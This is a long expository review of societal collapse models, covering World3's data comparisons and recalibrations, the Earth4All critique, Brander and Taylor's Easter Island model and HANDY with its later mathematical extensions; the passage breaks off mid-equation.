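In 2008, 2012 and 2014, Turner compared three of the twelve 1972 runs with data. These were the standard run, the run with comprehensive technology, and the stabilised world, in which people limit both population and industry. He compared eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, services and industrial output per person, pollution, and the fraction of resources remaining. Several are not measured directly, so he used stand-ins, including atmospheric CO2 for pollution and fossil fuels for resources. Because estimates of the original fuel stock vary widely, he used both a high and a low estimate.

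Turner used two measures of fit. One combined the percentage gap between model and data at the latest date with the percentage gap between their recent rates of change. The other was the normalised root mean square deviation, which is the typical size of the gap over the whole period divided by the average of the data, so a value of 0.2 means a typical gap of 20 per cent of that average. He concluded that the data followed the standard run much more closely than the other two scenarios.

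Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) not only tested World3 but adjusted it to data from 1995 to 2012, starting from the second run, which has doubled resources. They noted that resources and persistent pollution are hard to assess from the available data, so they concentrated on the variables that drive growth. Their calibration indicated that society had invested more in pollution control, farm productivity and services than in the original run. Branderhorst points out that they did not run the adjusted model into the future, so their work does not show whether those investments prevent the collapse.

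Branderhorst published her own comparison in a journal in 2021, under the name Gaya Herrington. She used ten variables and the 2004 version of the model, and added the run with doubled resources to Turner's three runs.

| World3 variable | Data used |
|---|---|
| Population, birth rate, death rate | United Nations and World Bank figures |
| Food per person | Calories available per person per day, up to 2013 |
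| Industrial output per person | Index of industrial production; investment in buildings and machinery |
| Services per person | Education index; shares of world output spent on education and health |
| Pollution | CO2 above its 1900 level; discarded plastic |
| Resources remaining | Two sets of fossil fuel estimates; 21 metals |
| Human welfare | United Nations Human Development Index |
| Ecological footprint | Global Footprint Network accounts |

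Where the units differed, she rescaled the data to match the model in 1990, so the comparison was mostly between the shapes of the curves. She counted a run as the best fit for a variable if it came closest and stayed within limits of 20 per cent for the level and the typical gap, and 50 per cent for the rate of change. Runs that tied each received a point.

| Comparison | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world | No run fitted |
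|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner 2014, 1972 model | 6 | Not tested | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 1972 model | 3 | Not tested | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Branderhorst, 2004 model | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The data lay closest to two runs, one ending in a collapse through pollution and the other in a moderate decline. She had expected the standard run to fit best. The stabilised world run fitted worst.

### Why the test could not separate the runs

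All the runs use the same equations and start from the same values in 1900. Doubling the resource stock has little effect on the simulated economy until extraction becomes expensive, and the policies of the stabilised world begin only in 2002. Large stocks such as people and factories then take years to respond. The runs are therefore nearly the same for most of their history, and data can favour one over another only where they differ by more than the errors in the data.

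In Branderhorst's comparison the gap was usually much smaller. For population, the standard run was 6 per cent too low, and the runs with doubled resources and comprehensive technology were each 5 per cent too low. For human welfare, all four runs came within 3 per cent of the data. These differences are far smaller than her 20 per cent allowance for error. For pollution, the four runs had not yet diverged.

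The rate of change often determined which run fitted best, and it is a volatile measure. If an index rises from 100 to 101 while the model has it rising from 100 to 104, the levels differ by only 3 per cent, but the model's rate of change is 300 per cent too high. For the ecological footprint, all four runs were within 20 per cent on the level but 247 to 940 per cent off on the rate of change. For welfare, the comprehensive technology run fitted best only because its rate of change was 42 per cent off, within the 50 per cent limit, while the others were 66 to 125 per cent off. Branderhorst warned that a single extra year of data could overturn such results.

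Branderhorst's resource comparison is also flawed. She set the original stock to 1 in every run and treated the standard and doubled-resource runs as having the same curve. But the same extraction uses up half as large a share of a stock twice as big, so her treatment removes the main difference between the two runs.

Two of the model's early predictions could be checked against data. By the mid-2010s, all four runs had food per person already falling and the death rate no longer falling. In reality, food supplies per person were still rising and death rates were still falling. This counts against the timing of all four runs but does not rule out a later decline.

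Branderhorst read the generally close match as evidence of World3's accuracy. It is fairly weak evidence, because most of these quantities changed smoothly over the period and simple trend lines might have matched them as well. For example, *The Limits to Growth* projected about 380 parts per million of CO2 for 2000, close to the measured 370, by extending the trend in emissions rather than by using World3.

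### The 2023 refit

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Arjuna Nebel and three colleagues at a university in Cologne used a computer to search for better values for 35 of World3's parameters. They compared the model's output with eight series of data on population, industrial production, food, CO2, fossil fuel use, education, human development and the ecological footprint. Each series covered 50 years, except the one for services, which covered 30. They compared levels for population, human development and the footprint, and yearly percentage changes for the other five, whose units did not match the model's. They then averaged the errors, giving population the most weight.

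The search varied each of the 35 parameters in turn, trying values from half to one and a half times the starting value in 60 steps while the other 34 stayed fixed. It then kept the one change that reduced the total error most and began again. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 rounds. A search like this can stop at a set of values that no single change improves, even though changing several parameters together would give a better fit. Nebel and colleagues acknowledged this risk, repeated the search from different starting points and got similar total errors.

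The total error was 0.27, 18 per cent lower than the standard run's 0.33. Some parameters had to change substantially.

| Parameter | Default value | Refitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Average life of factories and machines | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to turn land over to urban and industrial use | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Time to notice a food shortage | 2 years | 0.6 years |
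| Original resource stock | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |
| Share of working-age people in the labour force | 75 per cent | 102 per cent |

Several of these values are hard to accept. Factories and machines do not wear out in two years, so the first change probably corrects a faulty starting value. A labour force cannot exceed the working-age population. The pollution delay of more than a century may result from using CO2 as the only measure of pollution, a simplification that Nebel and colleagues suspect shifted the pollution curve. With 35 parameters and eight mostly smooth series, the data may barely constrain many of the parameters, and the search will then adjust them to compensate for errors elsewhere.

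The improvement was also uneven. The error fell by 40 per cent for industrial output and 50 per cent for pollution, but it doubled for human welfare, and the fit to food and resources became slightly worse. Resource depletion causes the collapse in the refitted model, and the fossil fuel data now support that part of the model less well than before.

With the new values, industrial output peaks at about the time of the study. Food and population peak a few years later than in the standard run, with population reaching a higher level. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, near the end of the century. Nebel and colleagues put the collapse between 2024 and 2030. They warned that the timing of the peaks was unreliable and that the curves have no meaning after the turning point, since people would reorganise their economy in a collapse. Bardi, in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?* (2025), nevertheless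 took the curves as a sign that industry and food could soon fall together, and population a few years later.

### The new dates against the data of 2025 and 2026

The predicted slump in industry did not come on time. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends*, Warm (2026) ran the model with Nebel's values and found that industrial output should have collapsed by 2025 at the latest. He compared this with motor vehicle production, which peaked in 2017 but recovered to a second peak in 2025. Crude oil production in August 2025 almost equalled its record of November 2018, and Chinese coal production rose by about 1.7 per cent in 2025. Cereal and meat production had not declined by 2023, the last year of his data. World population was still rising in 2026.

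Nebel and colleagues saw a falling human development index from 2019 and a rising death rate in 2020 as early signs of the turning point. The Covid-19 pandemic explains both more simply. Warm thinks the pandemic also distorted the economic data used in the refit and made the resource stock look too small.

Warm therefore adjusted the resource stock until industrial output in the model matched vehicle production as closely as possible. The best fit was 1.55 trillion units, compared with Nebel's 1.3 trillion. He treated a unit as a ton of fossil fuel and checked the figure by Hubbert linearisation, which plots the ratio of each year's production to cumulative production against cumulative production. If the points form a straight line, extending it to zero gives the total that people will ever extract. The method gave 2.05 trillion tons for the whole world, or 1.8 trillion when he analysed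 China separately. He acknowledged that the model's resource units may not correspond to tons of fuel.

Warm's own version puts the industrial peak at about 2026, with population falling from around 2030. This result is much weaker than the 2023 refit because he fitted only one parameter to the output of one industry. He also found that the vehicle data up to 2025 were consistent with three different resource stocks, and that only the figures for 2026 to 2028 could distinguish between them. Both refits place the peak at about the date of the refit. If each new year of growth leads to a larger estimate of the resource stock, such a forecast will always put the decline just ahead, and no year of growth will count against it.

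### Earth4All

For the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, a new team worked with the Club of Rome on a successor model, Earth4All, and presented it in the 2022 book *Earth for All*. Nebel and colleagues describe its main additions as separate world regions, measures of inequality and social tension, and a larger role for the climate crisis. Unlike World3, it calculates global warming in degrees. Its two main scenarios run from 1980 to 2100. In "Too Little Too Late", warming and social tension increase and wellbeing declines. In "Giant Leap", an ambitious package of policies reverses these trends. Neither scenario contains the sharp falls of World3's collapsing runs.

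The harshest criticism came from researchers who work in the same tradition. Kristín Vala Ragnarsdóttir, a member of the Club of Rome, and three colleagues sent the organisation a review of the model's code. Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues (2024) argue in *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)* that prescribed curves, rather than feedback, produce the model's outcomes. They say the modellers chose values for 1980 and 2100 and joined them with smooth curves, known as forcing functions. When the reviewers removed the most obvious ones, the model went out of control.

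They also found that Earth4All has no stock of natural resources, so it cannot reproduce the depletion that ends growth in World3's standard run. It lacks a carbon balance, which would ensure that every ton of carbon emitted ends up in the air, in the sea or on land. It calculates warming from emissions by simple scaling and prescribed curves. Because the modellers have largely fixed the temperature in advance, the model cannot show whether feedback between people and climate leads to a threshold.

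The errors in the population sector are easier to see. No one dies in the three age groups under 60. After 2100, when the prescribed curves end, the number of people aged 20 to 40 falls to several hundred million below zero. This produces negative births, and humanity dies out shortly after 2200 in both scenarios. The labour sector can also employ more people than there are of working age.

The reviewers rejected the defence that nobody meant the model to run past 2100. That defence partly excuses the extinction result, since a model need not work outside the period it was built for. It does not excuse the missing resources and carbon, which affect every run within that period. Ragnarsdóttir and colleagues concluded that the model could not be repaired and asked the Club of Rome to remove it from its websites.

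Preset outcomes are an extreme form of a problem that *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) identifies in World3 itself. The paper argues that the Meadows team built its twelve 1972 scenarios and the later updates as a series of increasing interventions, in which the world avoids collapse only by stabilising population, capital and pollution together through global coordination. It also argues that the model leaves out questions such as who owns the capital. Comparisons with data cannot settle this objection, because they can only show which of the runs the modellers chose to make fits best.

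## HANDY, 2014: nature, wealth and two classes

World3 treats the world's people as a single group, so it cannot show whether the division between rich and poor affects a collapse. HANDY centres on that division and has only four equations. It is based on a much older model of wolves and rabbits, which two economists had already adapted to the people and forests of Easter Island.

### From wolves and rabbits to Easter Island

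Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently derived the predator–prey equations in the 1920s:

dx/dt = ayx − bx
dy/dt = cy − dxy

Here x is the number of wolves and y the number of rabbits. Wolves die at a rate b, and their birth rate rises by a for each additional rabbit. Rabbits multiply at a rate c, and each wolf kills a fraction d of them every year. Both populations stay constant if there are c/d wolves and b/a rabbits.

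Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, give an example with a steady state of 150 wolves and about 670 rabbits. The run starts with 100 wolves and 1,000 rabbits. The wolves multiply until they have eaten too many rabbits, then starve, and the rabbits recover. The cycle repeats at the same size forever because only the wolves limit the rabbits.

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, replaced the wolves with islanders and the rabbits with the island's forest and soil:

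dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − αβLS
dL/dt = L(b − d + φαβS)

S is the stock of forest and soil, and L is the number of people. The stock regrows logistically at a rate r, and K is the largest stock the island can hold. People spend a share β of their labour on harvesting, and α sets how much a worker harvests from a given stock. The letters b and d now stand for the birth and death rates without any harvest. Because d exceeds b, the population grows only if the harvest, weighted by φ, more than makes up the difference.

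Brander and Taylor counted time in decades. They set K at 12,000 units, r at 0.04, α at 0.00001, β at 0.4, φ at 4 and the shortfall of births at 0.1. Their simulation starts with 40 settlers arriving on the island in about AD 400. With these values, the steady state has a stock of 6,250 units of forest and soil and about 4,800 people. The simulated population overshoots that level, peaking at about 10,000 some 900 years after the landing. The stock is lowest about 250 years later, and by 1722, when the first Europeans arrived, about 3,800 people are left. The usual estimate for that year was 3,000. Logistic regrowth damps the cycle, so the population would eventually settle.

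Brander and Taylor also used the model to suggest why other Polynesian islands had no such crash. Easter Island's palm took 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere took seven to ten. When they raised the growth rate r from 0.04 to 0.35, the population peaked at 42,245 and settled at 41,927, a decline too small to detect archaeologically. They called their conversion of fruiting times into growth rates "very rough".

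### The evidence against an Easter Island collapse

The accepted history that Brander and Taylor set out to explain has changed considerably since 1998. They assumed that settlers arrived around 400, that the forest had gone by 1400, and that hunger and war then cut the population from about 10,000 to 3,000.

Archaeologists now mostly date the settlement to around 1200, although some argue for an earlier presence. The model's population takes 900 years to peak, so if the same equations start in 1200, the population is still rising in 1722, at about 3,700 people. That is close to what the Dutch visitors found. However, the run leaves nearly nine-tenths of the forest and soil stock intact, while the actual palm forest had largely disappeared by 1722.

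The number of radiocarbon dates from a period is a rough guide to its population. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2020), in *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society*, used such dates to argue that the population fell between 1430 and 1550 and again between 1640 and 1700, as the palms disappeared and the climate grew drier. DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, objected that the curve for converting radiocarbon ages into calendar years is steep in the fifteenth century, which can produce a false spike followed by a false decline. They simulated this effect and fitted four growth models to 201 dates, and all four models showed steady growth until 1722. There were too few dates to show whether forest loss or climate affected the population, but the dates did not support a crash.

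Evidence about food supply supports the same conclusion. The islanders grew sweet potatoes in rock gardens, fields covered with stones that kept the soil moist and added nutrients. Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024), in *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, used satellite images to identify 0.76 square kilometres of these gardens, compared with earlier estimates of 4.9 to 21.1. Those earlier estimates implied that the gardens could feed more than 16,000 people. Davis and colleagues calculate that the gardens alone could feed at most about 3,900, and their average estimate, which includes fish and other crops, is about 3,000. These figures may be low, because later building and farming have probably destroyed some gardens. Three of the researchers also worked on the radiocarbon study, so the two results are not fully independent.

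A separate team, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before the 1860s, in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*. A severe crash leaves later generations with fewer ancestors, which shows in their DNA. The team simulated many population histories and compared them with the genomes. Histories in which half the people or fewer survived a crash in the 1600s did not match, and the best match had no crash. A small decline would be harder to rule out. In Brander and Taylor's run, 38 per cent of the peak population is left in 1722, but the fall is spread over about four centuries.

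The islanders did clear the forest, with help from the rats that came with them. But the disaster that nearly wiped them out came after European contact and involved disease, slave raiding and forced labour (Marshall, 2026, *What really happened on Easter Island?*). Only about 110 people remained after the Peruvian slave raids and the smallpox epidemic of the 1860s.

This removes the historical match that was the main support for Brander and Taylor's equations, but it doesn't refute them, because they can also produce smooth growth. Taylor later added a tipping point to the model in *Environmental crises*, so that from some starting conditions both the resource and the people die out. The 1998 version cannot produce that outcome with its Easter Island values.

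### HANDY's four equations

Motesharrei and colleagues, a mathematician, a political scientist and an atmospheric scientist, learned of Brander and Taylor's work only when the journal's editors pointed it out. Their own model differs in two ways. People can store a surplus, which the paper calls wealth, and live on it when production falls short. An elite controls that store and pays itself more than it pays the commoners, who do all the work. The four stocks are commoners (x_C), elites (x_E), nature (y) and wealth (w):

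dx_C/dt = β_C x_C − α_C x_C
dx_E/dt = β_E x_E − α_E x_E
dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δx_C y
dw/dt = δx_C y − C_C − C_E

The first two lines are births minus deaths. Nature regrows logistically and shrinks as commoners extract from it. Everything they extract goes into the store of wealth, from which both classes consume amounts C_C and C_E.

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
|---|---|---|
| β_C, β_E | Birth rates of commoners and elites, per year | 0.03 |
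| α_m, α_M | Lowest and highest death rates, per year | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| s | Subsistence pay per commoner per year | 0.0005 |
| ρ | Wealth per commoner below which pay falls | 0.005 |
| γ | Regeneration factor of nature | 0.01 |
| λ | Nature's capacity, its size when nobody uses it | 100 |
| δ | Depletion factor: the share of nature that one worker extracts per year | Varies between runs |
| κ | Elite pay as a multiple of commoner pay | 1, 10 or 100 |

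Most runs start with 100 commoners, untouched nature and no wealth. The paper measures nature and wealth in an invented unit, the eco-dollar.

The rules for consumption depend on a threshold level of wealth, w_th:

w_th = ρx_C + κρx_E
C_C = min(1, w/w_th) × s x_C
C_E = min(1, w/w_th) × κs x_E

While wealth is above the threshold, each commoner receives a salary of s per year and each member of the elite receives κs. Since ρ is ten times s, the threshold equals ten years of these salaries for the whole population. Below it, salaries fall in proportion to the remaining wealth, reaching zero when none is left.

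Death rates follow from what people consume:

α_C = α_m + max(0, 1 − C_C/(s x_C)) × (α_M − α_m)
α_E = α_m + max(0, 1 − C_E/(s x_E)) × (α_M − α_m)

The death rate among commoners is 1 per cent a year when they are fully fed and rises to 7 per cent when they have nothing to eat. The same rule applies to elites, but they normally consume κ times the subsistence amount. If κ is 100, elites go hungry only after wealth has fallen below a hundredth of the threshold, long after commoners have begun to starve.

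The equation multiplies the small regeneration factor by λ, so badly depleted nature grows at a rate of 1 per year when nobody is using it, about 250 times as fast as Brander and Taylor's forest. Overshoot therefore has a different origin in HANDY, where nature responds quickly to overuse but the store of wealth hides the damage from the people living on it.

### Carrying capacity and the best depletion rate

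With no elites, the carrying capacity follows in three steps. The population is constant when the death rate equals the birth rate, and this fixes how well fed people are. Setting α_C = β_C in the death-rate rule gives

w/w_th = (α_M − β_C)/(α_M − α_m) = η

With the usual values, η is (0.07 − 0.03)/(0.07 − 0.01), or two-thirds. At the steady state, everyone therefore lives on two-thirds of subsistence pay and the death rate is three times its healthy level, so hunger limits the population at HANDY's carrying capacity.

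Wealth is constant when each worker produces what each person consumes, so δy = ηs and y = ηs/δ. Nature is constant when regrowth equals extraction, so γ(λ − y) = δx_C. Combining the two gives the carrying capacity, χ:

χ = (γ/δ)(λ − ηs/δ)

The steady state supports the most people when nature regrows fastest, which happens at half its capacity, y = λ/2. Putting this into y = ηs/δ gives the optimal depletion factor, δ*, and the maximum carrying capacity, χ_M:

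δ* = 2ηs/λ = 2 × 0.667 × 0.0005 / 100 = 6.67 × 10⁻⁶
χ_M = γ(λ/2)²/(ηs) = 0.01 × 2,500 / 0.000333 = 75,000

Nature yields at most 25 eco-dollars a year, and each person consumes a three-thousandth of an eco-dollar. The paper prints the same value for δ*. It plots populations as fractions of χ_M, which its formula puts at 75,000 for the usual parameters.

A higher δ makes each worker more productive, but above δ* it lowers the number of people the society can support, because nature settles at a level where it regrows more slowly. Brander and Taylor found the same effect for better harvesting methods once the resource is below half its maximum. If δ is below half of δ*, the workers cannot feed themselves even from untouched nature, and the modelled society dies out. Motesharrei and colleagues comment that real people would extract more.

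### Runs without inequality

The egalitarian runs have no elites. Motesharrei and colleagues raised δ step by step and kept everything else fixed. The carrying capacities below follow from the formula.

| Depletion factor | Carrying capacity | Nature at the steady state | What the run does |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ* | 75,000 | 50 per cent of capacity | Soft landing |
| 2.5 δ* | 48,000 | 20 per cent | Overshoots, swings and settles |
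| 4 δ* | 32,800 | 12.5 per cent | Repeated booms and collapses |
| 5.5 δ* | 24,800 | 9 per cent | Full collapse with no recovery |

The paper sets no numerical criterion for collapse and sorts collapses by what runs out first. In these runs nature runs out first, so the collapses are "Type-N", reversible at 4 δ* and irreversible at 5.5 δ*. The paper classes Brander and Taylor's Easter Island run as an oscillation towards a steady state rather than a collapse.

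In HANDY's equations, stored wealth produces the largest overshoot. At a depletion factor of 5.5 δ*, extraction outruns nature's regrowth once there are about 27,000 commoners. By then they have stored roughly 1,800 eco-dollars, eighteen times nature's full capacity. This wealth sustains full consumption for more than fifty years while the population grows by 2 per cent a year, tripling to more than 80,000 even though almost nothing is left to extract.

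Motesharrei and colleagues regard the irreversible collapse as a distinctive strength of HANDY, because other models had needed an extra mechanism to produce one. This is doubtful, because regrowth and extraction in the nature equation are both proportional to y, so y can become tiny but never zero. Once the population has fallen far enough, nature regrows at a rate of up to 1 per year, while the population shrinks by at most 4 per cent a year. I calculate roughly that nature recovers while a few hundred people are still alive. But the paper's simulations advance in one-year steps, and at this depletion factor a single step can remove more nature than is left. The permanence of the collapse therefore seems to come from the numerical method, which mathematicians have since analysed in more detail.

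The equitable runs add people who do not work but receive the same pay, such as students, pensioners and managers. With one non-worker for every four workers, each worker has to produce a quarter more, and the optimal depletion factor rises to 8.33 × 10⁻⁶. The maximum capacity is still 75,000, of whom 60,000 work. Raising δ leads through the same sequence, with oscillation at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, repeated collapses at 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ and a full collapse at 4.33 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper gives the last two as 3.46 and 5 times the optimum, but they are 3.6 and 5.2 times.)

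Motesharrei and colleagues then avoided that full collapse by raising the ratio of non-workers to workers from 0.25 to 6. This puts the same δ just below the new optimum, and the run ends in a soft landing. They suggest that shorter working hours for everyone would have the same effect. The suggestion follows from the model's premise that the danger is extracting too much per head, and shorter hours would fail in a society whose workers could barely feed themselves.

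### Runs with an elite

The run that drew the most attention keeps the depletion factor at δ*, the best value for an equal society, but adds an elite of 0.001 people who each consume a hundred times as much as a commoner. For about 500 years the run looks like the soft landing. Then the elite becomes large enough to drain the store of wealth. The commoners starve first and the elite follows, while nature recovers completely. In the paper's terms, this is a "Type-L" collapse, because the society runs out of labour.

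This happens because of the death-rate rule. When the commoners reach their steady state, hunger has raised their death rate to match their birth rate, but the elites are still well fed and keep growing by 2 per cent a year. At that rate, 0.001 people become 750 in about 680 years, and 750 elites consume as much as 75,000 commoners. Starting with a smaller elite would only delay the collapse.

Adding heavy depletion speeds up the collapse. With κ at 100, an initial elite of 0.2 and δ at fifteen times the optimum, the whole system collapses within about 250 years of the peak in wealth, and nature collapses too.

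Motesharrei and colleagues argue that elites, protected by their wealth, can carry on as usual while commoners are already in trouble. Elites can also point to the long period of apparent stability as a reason to change nothing. The paper suggests that this may be how the rulers of Rome and the Maya let their societies fail.

Two further runs with κ at 10 do reach a steady state, one smoothly and the other, at about twice the depletion, after oscillating. Motesharrei and colleagues present them as evidence that a society can avoid collapse by limiting inequality and population growth. The parameter values fit that description poorly, because the elite birth rate falls from 0.03 to 0.02 but the commoner birth rate more than doubles, to 0.065. In the steady state η is one-twelfth, so commoners live on a twelfth of subsistence pay and 6.5 per cent of them die each year. These deaths balance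 the births, so the population is stable with commoners close to the worst famine the model allows.

These values were necessary because a steady state containing both classes requires an exact balance:

(α_M − β_E)/(κ(α_M − α_m)) = (α_M − β_C)/(α_M − α_m)

If the two birth rates are equal, this holds only when κ is 1.

### What the critics objected to

HANDY does not include CO2 or temperature. It lumps forests, soils, minerals and fossil fuels into one regenerating stock and treats pollution as a further reduction of that stock. Technology has no net effect, because Motesharrei and colleagues assume that efficiency gains and increased consumption cancel out. They did not fit the model to data from any society. They offer it for "thought experiments", and their parameter values are illustrative. Motesharrei's doctoral thesis, *Minimal Models of Human-Nature Interaction* (2014), argues that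 models should link population and climate in both directions, and contains a separate model that does this for water supply around Phoenix, Arizona.

Critics have objected that HANDY assumes its conclusion about inequality, and its equations largely support this objection. If both classes have the same birth rate, the ratio of elites to commoners can never fall, because elites never die at a higher rate than commoners. Nobody moves between classes, elite families never lose their fortunes, and starving commoners never force a change in pay. Any pay ratio κ above 1, even 1.01, therefore eventually leads to collapse. The finding that collapse is very hard to avoid in an unequal society follows from a permanent class division with a fixed pay ratio, so it is of little use for understanding societies where inequality rises and falls.

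Motesharrei and colleagues reply that the division reflects history, in which elites have controlled the surplus and left most people at or near subsistence. They concede that a constant κ is a limitation, and they planned a later version in which inequality would respond to other parts of the model. That version would be a real test, because elites who had to pay more when labour became scarce might not destroy the society.

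The eco-dollar has also been criticised. Motesharrei and colleagues explain that nature and wealth need the same unit because wealth comes out of nature. The choice of unit is harmless, since changing its size leaves every population in the model unchanged. But nobody has measured λ, s or δ for a real society. The 75,000 therefore cannot be matched to one, and nobody can tell whether a given country is at δ* or at five times that level.

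Historians and archaeologists can reasonably object that the model ignores the particular causes of each collapse. The paper argues that these causes explain too little. Minoan Crete rebuilt its palaces after repeated earthquakes, and the Roman and Han empires held off their neighbours for centuries before those neighbours overran them. On this view, something else must have made these societies vulnerable, and the model is an attempt to describe it in general terms.

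This is a fair argument for looking for a common mechanism, but the paper's examples do not show that HANDY describes it. The paper names Easter Island as a case of exhausted nature, though the later evidence shows no collapse there before European contact. It names the Maya as a case of lost labour, on the grounds that nature recovered but the population did not. Brander and Taylor had attributed the Maya collapse mainly to deforestation and soil erosion, which is the opposite type in HANDY's scheme. Since a suitable choice of κ and δ yields either type, a list of past collapses cannot confirm the model.

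Much of the early attention to HANDY focused on NASA's involvement rather than the equations. In March 2014, news reports credited a draft of the paper to NASA before it was published. The agency had partly funded the work through a grant from its Goddard Space Flight Center. On 20 March it issued a statement that the paper "was not solicited, directed or reviewed by NASA". The researchers had used tools developed for a separate NASA activity, and the agency did not endorse their conclusions. Motesharrei and colleagues printed the full statement at the end of the published paper.

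## Resource and waste models after HANDY, 2015 to 2026

The 2014 conclusions about HANDY came from a small number of computer runs. Mathematicians have since proved one of these conclusions and found limits to others. Newer models keep HANDY's basic design and add non-renewable resources, a warming climate or lasting damage to nature.

### Why a permanent elite always dies out

Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population collapse in Elite-dominated societies*, proved that HANDY ends in collapse, meaning that both populations fall towards zero over time, whenever its elite is permanent and better fed. Their proof covers every version in which the elites' growth rate per head is never below the commoners'. If both classes have the same birth rates, any pay ratio κ above 1 meets this condition.

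The proof follows the ratio of commoners to elites. This ratio can never rise, because elites always grow at least as fast as commoners. As in the 2014 runs, elites are still multiplying when hunger stops the commoners' growth, so the ratio drops by at least a fixed fraction each time the commoners' growth rate nears zero. The food supply limits the number of elites, so if the ratio falls to zero, the number of commoners must too, and the elites then starve because nobody is left to work.

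Akhavan and Yorke went on to drop the equations altogether. They showed that any society dies out if it meets five conditions:

- Populations and food supplies change smoothly.
- Elites are still growing when commoners have stopped.
- Elites never grow more slowly than commoners.
- No quantity grows without limit.
- Elites cannot live without the commoners' work.

The 2014 claim that inequality can destroy a society even if it does not overuse its resources holds for a much larger class of models than HANDY, including those in which harvests, weather and the pay ratio can vary over time.

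The theorem does not give the time to extinction. In the model, even a small pay gap eventually leads to extinction, but so slowly that it hardly matters on the timescale of a civilisation. With HANDY's usual values, once the commoners have stopped growing, the elite grows by 4 per cent a year times κ − 1, up to a maximum of 2 per cent, where κ is the pay ratio. The elite doubles every 35 years at a pay ratio of 1.5 or more, every 170 years or so at 1.1, and about every 1,700 years at 1.01.

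### What happens when people can change class

Akhavan and Yorke let some elites become commoners to find out how real societies might escape collapse. The number who do so each year is proportional to the square of the elite population, so a larger elite loses a larger share of its members. They compare this to primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits everything and his siblings have to find another living. In their example, the society settles at a steady state.

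Downward mobility prevents the society from collapsing, but commoners still go hungry in the steady state. The equations balance only if commoners die faster than they are born and former elites make up the loss.

Shillor and Ali Kadhim (2023), in *Analysis and simulations of the HANDY model with social mobility*, allowed people to move in both directions between commoners and elites, and separated renewable from non-renewable resources. Even when each elite consumed ten times as much as a commoner, the modelled society reached a steady state, with about 22,600 commoners and 35,000 elites. Before it settled, higher pay ratios caused larger swings, in which the populations almost died out.

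However, their elite is very open. In each time unit 8.5 per cent of commoners move up and 7.5 per cent of elites move down, so a stay in the elite lasts about 13 time units on average. These results show that HANDY needs closed classes to produce its inequality collapse. Distributing resources equally, as advised in 2014, is therefore only one way to avoid collapse.

Giraud (2014), in *A Monetary Multisectoral Model for Human and Nature Interaction*, objected that HANDY contains no economic forces that could reduce depletion or make distribution fairer, and coupled HANDY to a model of wages, employment and private debt. Without state intervention, the modelled society collapses. It collapses sooner if the economy stays healthy, because a debt crisis reduces activity and so delays collapse. Strong public spending on cleaner energy, together with redistribution, can prevent collapse.

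### Starting points and shocks

HANDY's outcome also depends on where a society starts. In *Sustainability or societal collapse, dynamics and bifurcations of the handy model* (2023), the mathematician Arnaud Tonnelier varied the depletion rate and the pay ratio and worked out where the model ends up. For some values, a society that starts close enough to a steady state settles there, while one with the same parameters that starts further away goes through endless cycles of prosperity and collapse. A single large shock to the stocks could therefore push a settled society into the cycles.

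Patry, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability*, tested the effect of shocks. The team, which included all three of HANDY's creators, used the version of the model without elites and added or removed a random share of the population every year. At a noise level of 3 per cent, the yearly shock is smaller than 3 per cent about two-thirds of the time. The team ran each setting 1,000 times over 1,500 years and counted a run as collapsed once people, nature or wealth reached zero.

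| Depletion factor | Without shocks | With shocks |
|---|---|---|
| δ* | Soft landing | Under 10 per cent of runs collapse until noise reaches about 18 per cent; half collapse at 25 per cent |
| 2.5 δ* | Swings, then settles | More than 10 per cent of runs collapse once noise exceeds about 10 per cent |
| 4 δ* | Repeated booms and collapses | Under 1 per cent of runs die out at 3 per cent noise; over 40 per cent do at 10 per cent noise |
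| 5.5 δ* | Full collapse | At 3 per cent noise, 75 per cent of runs have died out by about year 550 and 90 per cent after year 1,000 |

The paper's abstract describes HANDY's results as robust to shocks of up to about 10 per cent, but its conclusion puts the limit at about 3 per cent. The results support the lower figure, since 10 per cent noise causes many societies that would otherwise cycle to go extinct. Even 3 per cent noise tests only small, frequent shocks. The simulated population then falls by 9 per cent in one year only about once in 740 years, so the test does not cover events like a plague that kills a third of the population. Patry and colleagues argue that such large shocks are very rare.

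The last row of the table is also relevant to the 2014 claim that an equal society can collapse permanently. With small shocks, about a quarter of the runs continued past the point where the undisturbed society died out, which suggests that it only narrowly went extinct. Patry and colleagues confirm that calculating in steps can push nature below zero. Their program then sets it to zero, from which it cannot regrow. Shillor and Ali Kadhim proved that renewable resources never reach zero in the exact equations of their version. Both findings suggest that the numerical method makes the equal society's collapse permanent, whereas extinction under a permanent elite follows from the equations.

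### Adding non-renewable resources

Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, also left out the elite. They built on a simpler model from Grammaticos, Willox and Satsuma (2019), *Revisiting the Human and Nature Dynamics model*, and gave non-renewable resources their own equation:

dx/dt = A(r)x
dy/dt = y(C − y) − hxy/(x + y)
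dz/dt = hxy/(x + y) + gxw/(x + w) − B(r)x
dw/dt = −g′xw/(x + w)

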